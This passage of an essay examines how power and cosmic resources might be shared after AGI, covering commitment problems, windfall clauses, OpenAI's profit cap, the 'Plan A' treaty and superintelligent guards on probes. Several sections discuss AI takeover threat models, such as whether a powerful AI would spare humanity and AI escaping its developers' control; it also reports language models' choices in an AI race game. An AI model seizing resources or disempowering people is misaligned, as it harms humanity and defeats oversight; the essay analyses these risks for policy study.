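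Sharing galaxies could bring far larger gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that one group wants a good society of a familiar kind, while a group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The first group takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy. Each group gets almost everything it wants, whereas a race between equals would give each an even chance of getting nothing.

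Different attitudes to time and risk allow similar trades. A government that discounts the future by 1 percent a year gives practically no weight to a galaxy that its probes will reach in a billion years, while a patient utilitarian does not mind the wait. The government could take the solar system and the nearest stars and leave the rest to the utilitarian. People with linear values should also be more willing than others to accept distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect them to end up with most of the resources, because everyone else would gladly sell.

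Two people with linear views who want the same galaxies for different purposes have much less to offer each other. At best, they could find one use of resources that nearly satisfies both, which would at most double what each would get from half of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who both prize worship but serve different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

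Some people take an offer of payment as an insult. Tomasik cites research showing that money can make people less willing to compromise over sacred values, but that they may give way if the other side concedes something it holds sacred. A believer who dreads what a rival would do with its galaxies might therefore care more about limiting the rival's conduct than about gaining territory. If the rival gave up practices the believer finds monstrous, the believer's s would rise, possibly above zero, even if the rival ceded no territory.

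Bargaining also makes room for threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of what trade had gained. The more a person cares about others, the more there is to threaten, so unselfish motives can be easy to exploit as well as hard to satisfy.

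### A million people with a galaxy each

Even selfish people with linear values could gain from sharing power. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves or with something that everybody values a little, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values their own copies 1,000 times as much as the shared good and doesn't care about anyone else's.

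If people act separately, each fills their galaxy with copies. Suppose each person values that outcome at 1. If they all agree to create the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much per galaxy, for a total of 1,000. Forethought calls this a moral public good because many people want it to exist for moral reasons and it benefits them whether or not they contribute.

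The gain depends on having enough people. In a second example, 10 billion people have $100 trillion to spend, and each values copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good:

- If one person controls all the money, that person spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on copies.
- If the money is divided equally but nobody coordinates, $4 trillion goes to basic needs and $96 trillion to copies.
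- If the money is divided equally and everyone coordinates, $1 trillion goes to basic needs and $99 trillion to the shared good.

With fewer than 5 billion people, the shared good would get nothing even if everyone coordinated. Forethought therefore favors spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. Voluntary deals are hard to sustain because each person would rather keep making copies while the others contribute. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused, and one that takes effect once 90 percent sign would tempt people to leave the signing to others.

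Wide distribution does not always help. Without coordination, it can reduce spending on shared goods, because satisfying many people's private wants takes more resources than satisfying one ruler's. If private wants stop at a fixed limit, a single ruler may contribute more than even a coordinated public would. Coordination doesn't change how much people give if they spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes whatever the results, which is close to how people give today. And people might coordinate only with their own nation. Someone who values national benefit 100 times as much as the universal good would rather join a billion compatriots than 10 billion people worldwide, which could leave two national blocs racing each other.

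The argument also gives a front-runner little reason to share power. In the million-person example, someone who won every galaxy and filled them all with copies would get 1,000,000, compared with 1,000 from the agreement. Ignoring the risk of disaster, anyone with more than a one in 1,000 chance of taking everything would rather race. Ordinary citizens and small countries have a strong selfish reason to prefer shared power, but a leading developer with the same values does not.

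Forethought gives one reason why even a sole ruler might choose the shared good. The universe may contain vast numbers of beings who reason alike but cannot communicate with each other. If so, one ruler's choice is evidence about what the others will choose, and a ruler who creates something they all value can expect them to do the same. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how similar the other beings are to the ruler.

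### Is a small share safe to hold?

A share is worth little if a stronger neighbor can take it. If an attacker needs R times the defender's resources to win, the smallest safe share against a single rival that holds everything else is 1/(1 + R). A state therefore needs half of all resources to be safe if attack and defense are evenly matched, and a quarter if the attacker needs three times as much. For 1 percent to be safe, the attacker would have to need 99 times as much. The distances between stars could make R very large, but large structures such as swarms of solar collectors might be hard to protect. Because nobody knows R, a cautious state may insist on a far larger share than it wants to use.

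Even if conquest were impossible, a neighbor could do harm. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) lists three ways. A neighbor could waste resources in a race to seize unclaimed stars. It could trigger a disaster that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows one. Or it could create suffering on an enormous scale within its own territory. The third would trouble the believer most, because the strong defenses that kept the believer's territory safe would also prevent anyone from stopping the rival.

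Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent guard to prevent such acts, and concedes that a flaw shared by all the guards would endanger every settlement at once. With or without guards, distance protects settlers only after they arrive. In the years between the first AGI and the first launches, both sides would still be on Earth, and one with a decisive strategic advantage could overpower a rival to whom it had promised a galaxy. Forethought also recommends assuring other countries that they will keep their sovereignty after AGI, so that they feel less need to race.

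## Could a promise to share be trusted?

A country that accepts a promise of galaxies has to wait for them, and by then the winner of the AI race may be too strong for anyone to enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, his 1995 paper on why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they want.

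Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. One has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting whoever wins. The stronger state expects 50 from war and the weaker expects 30, so any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 would be better for both than war. Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. Each side may hide its strength or resolve in order to get better terms, the territory may be hard to divide, or one side may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the deal. Galaxies are easy to divide, and inspectors can uncover some of what rivals hide, but neither fact makes a promise to share more believable.

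### A shift of power that never reverses

Suppose instead that the two states are equally strong today, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war. Both know that one of them will have AGI in two years and could then win any war without loss. That state promises to give the other one half of the territory. Once AGI arrives, the weaker state could only lose by fighting, so it would have to accept any share, even nothing. If it thinks the promise has a probability h of being kept, the promise is worth 50h, and it should fight now unless h is at least 80 percent. Fighting could mean bombing data centers or running a reckless AGI program of its own.

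In Fearon's account, a declining state may start such a war even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

Ordinary shifts of power are easier to manage because a rising state can compensate its rival in advance. In the example, an immediate transfer of 40 would keep the peace. But nobody can hand over galaxies before the first probes leave, and everything on Earth is a poor substitute. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, where a side's present resources count as 1 unit, giving a rival all of one's present wealth would raise the rival's utility by 0.3, while one percent of the cosmos would raise it by 18.

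Most promises between states also hold because a state that breaks them suffers later, through retaliation or lost trade. A lasting lead in AGI would remove that threat, since the loser could never punish a broken promise. Even a small difference in growth could have this effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years the American economy would have pulled ahead by a factor of nine.

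Fearon described two other forms of the problem, which also fit AGI. In one, striking first brings such an advantage that neither side can believe a promise to wait. In the other, the disputed thing is itself a source of power, like a mountain pass, so whoever gives some of it up will be less able to resist the next demand. Computing power and research secrets are also sources of power, so a state that hands them over to make a deal attractive loses some of its ability to enforce it.

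The law article *AI rights for human safety* describes the same problem between people and AI systems. In its models, each side does best to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict would harm both. It proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides can gain from many small deals over a long time. This requires courts that can bind both sides, but no court could bind a winner that controlled the cosmos.

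### Cheap is not the same as done

No outside force could make the winner share, so it would keep its promise only if it wanted to. Abundance seems to help, because a winner with logarithmic utility would lose almost nothing by giving away 0.1 percent of 10^20 units, but it would still need a reason to give them away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, made this argument about AI in a 2024 LessWrong essay. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, so an AI that captured the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, for $77. That was the same fraction of Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, and he would still refuse. An AI with at least one open-ended goal could always use a little more energy, so it would need a positive reason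 to leave any behind. Trade wouldn't provide one, because the AI could get more from using the sunlight itself than from anything people could make with it.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has argued on the same forum that a trace of concern for people would be enough for an AI to spare humanity. If doing so takes less than a billionth of the AI's resources, then an AI that cares about existing people a billionth as much as about its other goals will spare them. AI systems learn from human writing and from training meant to make them considerate, so Christiano thinks they could easily retain that much concern. He does not conclude that a takeover would be safe, since people could still die in the struggle for control. Skeptics answer that the AI might not care whether people live as they wish, and might satisfy its concern by keeping a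 few of them as specimens or by making something it liked better.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely an AI is to have a trace of the right kind of concern. There is much less doubt that human winners would have it, since almost everyone cares a little about strangers. Billionaires give away about 0.3 percent of their wealth each year, about seven million times the fraction that Arnault would refuse to give in Yudkowsky's example. But they choose who gets it, and a particular stranger who asks for $77 will probably get nothing.

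Scott Alexander applies the hopeful view to human winners in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged 10 percent of his wealth to people less fortunate. If a few company heads end up owning everything, Alexander jokes, the worst case for everyone else is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Such pledges depend on the giver's conscience, and Amodei's covers the needy, who may not include a defeated government.

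Human winners also have motives that the AI in Yudkowsky's essay lacks. People can hate their rivals, and when resources are abundant, acting on spite takes as little sacrifice as acting on kindness. In the logarithmic example, a winner that cared about its rival one forty-thousandth as much as about itself would give away 0.1 percent of the cosmos. A winner with an equally faint wish to harm its rival would give up just as much to keep the rival from having that share. A winner might also fear its rival. It might spare the defeated rival's citizens, which would take almost no resources, but refuse to give the rival its own star systems, which would give it the means to rebuild.

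A human winner would also rarely be one person. A government has officials and courts, a company has a board, and either would depend on an AI built by many people. A reply to the LessWrong essay *On owning galaxies* suggests that a company's AI will probably keep following its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, in the spirit the company intended. A specification is unlikely to require the AI to obey every order from the chief executive. Such an AI could restrain a leader who wanted to break a promise, if the company had written the promise into the AI before it became powerful.

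The essay calls talk of owning galaxies a failure of imagination, because an AI that could hand them out is more likely to wipe out humanity than to respect anyone's share. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi argues that economists who expect investors to end up with galaxies are assuming that private property rights will hold forever and at any scale, and that people will remain the main owners of capital.

### The windfall clause

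A windfall clause is a contract in which a company promises to donate a rising share of its profits once they become a large part of the world economy. Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors proposed it in a 2020 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Under one illustrative schedule, a company would donate nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A company earning 5 percent of world output would owe about 0.8 percent of world output, or 16 percent of its profits. The aim is for companies to sign early, when the promise costs them little because hardly any expect to earn that much.

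O'Keefe and co-authors mainly wanted a fairer division of the gains, while Bova and colleagues asked how the clause would affect a race. They extended the model by Armstrong and colleagues to include the fraction of the prize that the winner donates and how much each firm values those donations compared with keeping the money. If firms value the donations, the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the leader can take more safety precautions.

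In the earlier example, a leader who is 0.3 ahead and faces an enmity of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.5. Suppose every firm thinks a dollar of donations is worth half as much as a dollar of its own winnings. If the winner has to donate two thirds of the prize, the race changes as follows:

1. Winning safely is now worth 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.67 instead of 1.
2. Losing to a safe rival is worth (1/3 × 0.4) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.47 instead of 0.4.
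3. Losing is therefore worth 70 percent as much as winning, so the effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3.
4. This equals the leader's advantage, so the leader can choose complete safety.

The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because it trades an even chance at a larger prize for a smaller one it is sure to get. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.47. Bova and colleagues find that a leader in this position would sign if it valued donations at least a third as much as its own winnings.

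Firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead must pledge the whole prize to guarantee safety however large the gap turns out to be. The table applies the paper's formulas to the four races described earlier with a maximum capability of 2, in which firms learn everyone's capabilities after signing. The last column gives the minimum value firms must place on donations, relative to keeping the prize, for a full pledge to leave them better off.

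| Firms | Enmity | Chance of disaster without a clause | Lowest value of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 58% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 7% |

The more dangerous the race, the easier it is to persuade firms to sign, because they expect to gain less without the clause. Bova and colleagues still advise against making a race more dangerous to win signatures, because the negotiations might fail.

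Firms have to sign together, because a firm that stays out benefits from the others' restraint. The paper suggests a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. Bova and colleagues also found that firms usually would not want to leave once they learned who was ahead, though the leader might want a smaller pledge.

This shows that the clause could survive the race, but not that a winner would pay afterwards, when keeping everything is worth 1 and paying is worth 0.67. Bova and colleagues note that O'Keefe and co-authors saw the difficulty that a firm with windfall profits might be strong enough to disrupt the legal case against it. The paper's answer is that firms have much to gain from finding a way to bind themselves.

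A small extension of the example shows how much the missing trust could cost. Suppose everyone thinks there is some chance that whoever wins will keep the whole prize. The leader's risk of disaster is then:

- zero if everyone is certain that the winner will pay;
- 1.5 percent if the chance that it will pay is 99 percent;
- 12.5 percent if the chance is 90 percent;
- 37.5 percent if the chance is 50 percent;
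- 50 percent, as with no clause, if nobody expects payment.

A runner-up that trusts the leader to share but secretly plans to keep everything itself is nearly as dangerous as one that trusts nobody. Winning is still worth 1 to that firm and losing is worth 0.47, so the leader has to run a 44 percent risk to stay ahead. The sharing clause reduces the danger mostly by making victory less valuable, so it has to bind the firm that is tempted to overtake. Tan's equal split of the prize, which removes the reason to rush altogether, also has to bind that firm.

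### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried a version of this. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

At an event two months later, chief executive Sam Altman defended the cap by saying that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have that. A light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach, so Altman was talking about the cosmic resources described earlier.

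In October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the rest.

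The change may have helped the Foundation if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary success, but it leaves the Foundation much worse off in the case the cap was meant for. Suppose the capped claims totaled $1 trillion. If the company earned $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap and would now receive $260 billion. If it earned $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $99 trillion and would now receive $26 trillion, plus whatever its right to extra shares was worth. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the company earned about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI captured the light cone, investors would own nearly three quarters of it.

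In May 2025, Altman said that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. If he is right, the cap would have had little effect anyway, but if he is wrong, OpenAI gave up its promise shortly before it would have mattered. The change was legal, and the board, the investors and two state officials agreed to it. Humanity, which the cap was supposed to benefit, was represented only by the board and those officials. A promise that the company and its investors can renegotiate will last only as long as they find it convenient or a regulator refuses to let them drop it.

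### A plan to divide the galaxies

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which the United States and China agree to stop racing and delay superintelligence until 2040. They released it in July 2026 under the name "Plan A", call it the least bad plan they know of, and present it on its website as a recommendation, not a prediction. It includes a supplement on space governance and an epilogue about dividing the cosmos. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group took the galaxy auctions out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would find them too strange.

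In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim on cosmic resources and may sell it. Universal rights forbid slavery and torture, and a tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing the resources more slowly, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. It also warns that if people expect their shares to depend on bargaining power, they will spend the years before superintelligence collecting power instead of reducing the danger.

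Free sale of galaxies could produce the permanent inequality that critics of the epilogue reject. There are roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, and total private wealth is about $500 trillion. If the galaxies together sold for 1 percent of that wealth, each would cost about $250, and someone with $100 billion could buy 400 million of them, or 2 percent of the total. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade.

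Ownership might end up less concentrated than this. If most people valued their claims even slightly, all the money on Earth might buy only a small part of them. If all the galaxies together were priced at today's total wealth, each would cost $25,000, and the same $100 billion fortune would buy 4 million of them, or 0.02 percent. A very low price also makes the sale fragile. Owning a galaxy depends on a promise by whoever is strongest at the time, and a government a thousand years later could declare the sale unfair and cancel it.

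Some critics would ban the sale of claims, as American law bans the sale of organs and Social Security benefits. Others would allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leave each more distant shell of space to a later process, so people could correct mistakes between rounds. Both proposals aim to remove a perverse incentive. If wealth held on the day AGI arrives determines who owns the galaxies, everyone has a reason to take reckless risks before that day and to fight safety rules that might delay a payout.

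Another group objects to giving autocracies a share. A division that included China, for example, would give its government permanent rule over part of space and everyone who ever lived there. People with this objection resemble the believer in the earlier table who assigns negative value to a rival's territory.

### The bargain that has to come first

The two governments must agree to stop racing before any of this division can happen. In Plan A they do so without trusting each other. They track the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks this could cover 98.5 percent of the world's existing AI chips, and that a project using the remaining hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

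The AI Futures Project adds a threat, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put data centers where the other could destroy them, with China's in Canada, for example, and America's in Mongolia. A government that broke the agreement would then lose the machines it needed to profit from breaking it. This part of the plan addresses the commitment problem most directly, because the loser of the race could still punish a broken promise.

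The newsletter writer Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats a shared interest as a bargain each side would want to keep. Washington and Beijing could both fear uncontrolled AI but disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the most advanced research and who inspects military sites. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. In Fearon's terms, inspections can show whether a state is cheating, but they can't create a division that both sides prefer to continuing alone.

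Friedman also argues that exposed data centers could make a crisis worse. Nuclear submarines deter because they survive a first strike, but a data center that is easy to destroy gives each side a reason to act early, perhaps on a false alarm. Other states have interests too, including Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips, and Canada and Mongolia, which would host the hostages. Friedman would begin with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back.

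Even Plan A puts the chance that it happens at 3 to 15 percent, depending on the author, and estimates a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's sudden cooperation between leaders to a fairy tale. The plan's defenders answer that it does not rely on goodwill, and that China, which they think is behind, has reason to want an enforced tie.

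The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Astral Codex Ten concludes that an agreement on AI should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. In the scenario, this happens when both countries hand control of their nuclear weapons and a few other decisive powers to AI systems that they have checked together. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but neither government can attack the other.

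Having a shared AI enforce the agreement would solve the commitment problem in a way that no treaty can, because the enforcer would be stronger than either government and would not depend on either. But the arrangement would depend on each government being able to check that the other had not secretly shaped the AI to favor itself. A government that did so would have won the race while appearing to end it.

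Dominance in space could upset the balance even if data centers were still monitored. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock rivals out of space. If it could, a rival with a legal right to a hundred million galaxies would still need US permission to launch. The rival might jam or hack satellites, or attack launch sites. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, which would remove a weaker side's threat to retaliate if a promise were broken. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it, though a careful Chinese negotiator would probably want a stronger assurance.

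### An enforcer on every probe

Even if an agreement survives until the first launches, distance creates a new version of the problem among the settlers. If one galaxy conquered another, its neighbors might learn of it only millions of years later, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defenses and leave the punishment to others. In its essay on nightwatchmen, Forethought concludes that observing and punishing violations across such distances cannot work, and that enforcement must therefore be present in every star system from the start.

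The essay proposes that every probe carry a guard, a superintelligence stronger than anything else in its colony. The guard would watch industrial growth and check any new superintelligence built there. No probe could leave the colony without a copy of it. A short list of acts would be prohibited, but settlers would otherwise govern themselves. The space supplement to Plan A mentions the idea in one passage, as a way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources.

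Guards could also make trade possible between people who will never meet. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computations that produce pure happiness, and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl can't tell from a distance which computations Andy is running. News that Andy had cheated would take about two million years to arrive, and Earl would have kept his side of the deal all that time. A guard in each galaxy could inspect the computers and enforce the contract. Many of the trades described earlier, such as giving the Milky Way to one group and all other galaxies to another, would need something like this if either side owed the other anything after launch.

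The essay lists serious drawbacks. The guards would lock in a legal code for a very long time. The code could stop moral progress if it were too broad or too hard to change, and rogue settlers would be able to work around it if it were too narrow or too easy to change. The surveillance would have to cover every large industrial site and much of the computing in each system, which some people would consider an unacceptable loss of freedom.

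Identical guards might also share one flaw, but using different designs raises the chance that at least one is defective. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If every guard uses the same design, the chance that they all fail is 1 percent. Ten independent designs almost certainly would not all fail, but the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. Variety is therefore better against local crimes, such as mistreating the inhabitants of one system. A single design is safer against a weapon that could destroy the universe from any one place, because one failure anywhere would be enough to allow it.

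Forethought suggests that guards might switch themselves off once expansion has carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. Most future lives might be lived after that point, with no surveillance and no guards to stop anyone from creating suffering within their own territory. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could prove that a guard would enforce only the narrow code.

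Guards would not help a loser on Earth if the winner had already refused to give it a share. Whoever controls the launches chooses what the guards protect, and could have them enforce its ownership of everything as reliably as they would a fair division.

### Which devices bind before anyone wins

The devices differ in what makes a party keep its promise during the race and in what would make a winner keep it afterwards.

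| Device | While the race is open | After one side has won |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Courts and the other signatories | Courts, if the winner still obeys them |
| Profit cap | The board and state officials | The same people, if the winner still obeys them |
| Chip inspections | Each state can leave and resume racing | Nothing |
| Exposed data centers | Each state can destroy the other's | Nothing, once the winner can defend or replace them |
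| Jointly checked AI with control of weapons | Nothing until both states hand over control | The AI itself |
| Guards on probes | Nothing until the first launch | The guards, under the rules in force at launch |

Treaties on territory and space, like chip inspections, work as long as the parties can still hurt each other. A voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence depends on its signatories' goodwill from the start.

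A company's promise to share is strongest if the winner is based in a country whose government stays in charge. The government can tax or seize a company that refuses to pay, so a windfall clause between American laboratories could be quite trustworthy. The clause would offer little to China, which could not sue in a court that the winner's government controlled.

For rival states, the devices have to work in sequence. Inspections and exposed data centers could enforce the promise while neither side can win, and jointly checked AI could take over before either side can. Guards could then enforce the division in space. The most dangerous time is the handover to the jointly checked AI, when an inspected rival may be months from a decisive lead and the AI is not yet ready. A government that doubts the sequence will be finished in time has the same reason to race as one that has received no promise.

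## Do people cooperate less when more is at stake?

The race models describe what rational competitors should do, and the argument that sharing requires little sacrifice assumes that the value people place on gains follows a simple curve. Experiments with real money can test some of this. As the sums grow, people should cooperate less if larger prizes make them more ruthless, but settle more readily if sharing seems a smaller sacrifice when there is more to divide. None of the experiments below tests the whole argument, because none combines a race, a disaster that hits everyone and prizes of different sizes.

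### An AI race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of strangers played rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

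Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each for the round, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each.

The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The risk was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30 percent risk. The loser always kept its earnings from the rounds.

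The table shows a player's expected earnings, in units, under these rules in a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

| Player's choices | Rival always chooses Safe | Rival always chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in all nine rounds | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe once | 99.4 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe eight times | 24 | 16.6 |
| Unsafe in all nine rounds | 12.2 | 6.8 |

A single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always plays safe, and it raises expected earnings from 59 to 99. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, the best of these options is to lose narrowly on purpose, because only the winner can suffer the setback. A developer that lost the AGI race would not be protected in this way if the winner's AI escaped control. Tan's result, that the size of the disaster does not affect the decision, holds only if both sides are exposed to the disaster.

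Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict how they raced.

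Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the strongest was imitation. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same in the next round roughly doubled. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which the researchers attribute to fear of falling behind.

The evidence for that fear is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice were slightly lower for those further behind.

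These findings support one part of the prediction of more racing, the assumption that people hurry when a rival does. They cannot show whether a larger prize would make people hastier, because every pair played for the same 100 units. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), whose model in *To regulate or not* the game adapts, expect unsafe development to take over when the final prize far outweighs the earnings from each round, unless the risk is very high. In the game, the prize is already so large compared with those earnings that increasing it would add little to the incentive to choose Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single Unsafe choice against an always-safe rival raises expected earnings by 68 percent. If the prize were ten times larger, the gain would be 79 percent, and it could not exceed 80 percent however large the prize.

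### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. They kept the prize at 100 units, so this experiment does not test the effect of a larger prize either. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

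Most of the models were also more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and the human players used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95 percent of its games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People reacted only weakly to the same change.

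The models' behavior depended heavily on how the prompt described them. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a description of the company's executive, on a six-point scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government asked such a system for strategic advice, the answer might therefore reflect how the government had described its situation.

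It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

Adding competitors did not steadily increase the danger, although most race models would predict that it does. In races among three, four and five copies of itself, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. The trials were small, and earnings per round changed with the number of players, so the results are weak evidence against the race models.

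### Splitting or stealing a jackpot

Each episode of the British television show *Golden Balls* ended with two contestants secretly choosing to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half; if only one stole, that contestant got everything; and if both stole, neither got anything.

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 contestants in 287 episodes. The jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150 and averaged £13,416, about eight months of median British earnings at the time. If the other person splits, stealing wins the whole jackpot instead of half. If the other person steals, a contestant gets nothing either way. Stealing therefore doubles a contestant's expected winnings whatever the jackpot, so the size of the prize cancels out, as it does in most race models. A contestant who cared only about money would never split, but 53 percent did.

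Contestants cooperated less when the jackpot was larger, up to a point. For jackpots of up to £500, 73 percent of contestants split. The rate fell to about 45 percent for larger sums, and van den Assem and colleagues found no clear further change above £1,500. Many people still cooperated when it meant giving up a lot of money. If an opponent has a 45 percent chance of splitting, a contestant who chooses to split a £50,000 jackpot gives up £11,250 on average.

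This gives limited support to the prediction of more racing. People cooperated less as the sum rose from trivial to serious, but not as it rose further. Evidence from other shows is mixed. According to van den Assem and colleagues, earlier studies found that stakes hardly mattered on the American show *Friend or Foe*, where jackpots averaged about $3,500, while one study of a similar Dutch show found that people cooperated more when the stakes were higher.

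Contestants also seemed to compare the jackpot with what it might have been. Random draws decided the final sum, and the host announced the highest possible total beforehand. In the early episodes, doubling that highest total raised the chance of splitting by about 12 percentage points for the same actual jackpot. Van den Assem and colleagues describe a few thousand pounds as "big peanuts" because it looks small to someone who has just hoped for fifty thousand. The effect faded in later episodes, when contestants could have learned from watching the show what a normal jackpot was.

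Classroom versions of another game show, *Deal or No Deal*, support the same conclusion. Students became more cautious as the sums grew within a game, but they made similar choices whether the average prize was €40 or €400. Contestants on the television show behaved much the same with an average prize of €400,000. The absolute size of the sums seems to matter less than how they compare with others in the same game.

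This is a problem for Drexler's assumption that people judge outcomes against what they have now. If they instead judge them against the best outcome they have been told to expect, a government offered 1 percent of the reachable galaxies might see the offer mainly as a loss of the other 99 percent.

About half of the show's contestants explicitly promised to split before choosing, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. Although this made a promise a fairly reliable signal, contestants who received one were no more likely to split than those who did not.

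### Take it or leave it

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

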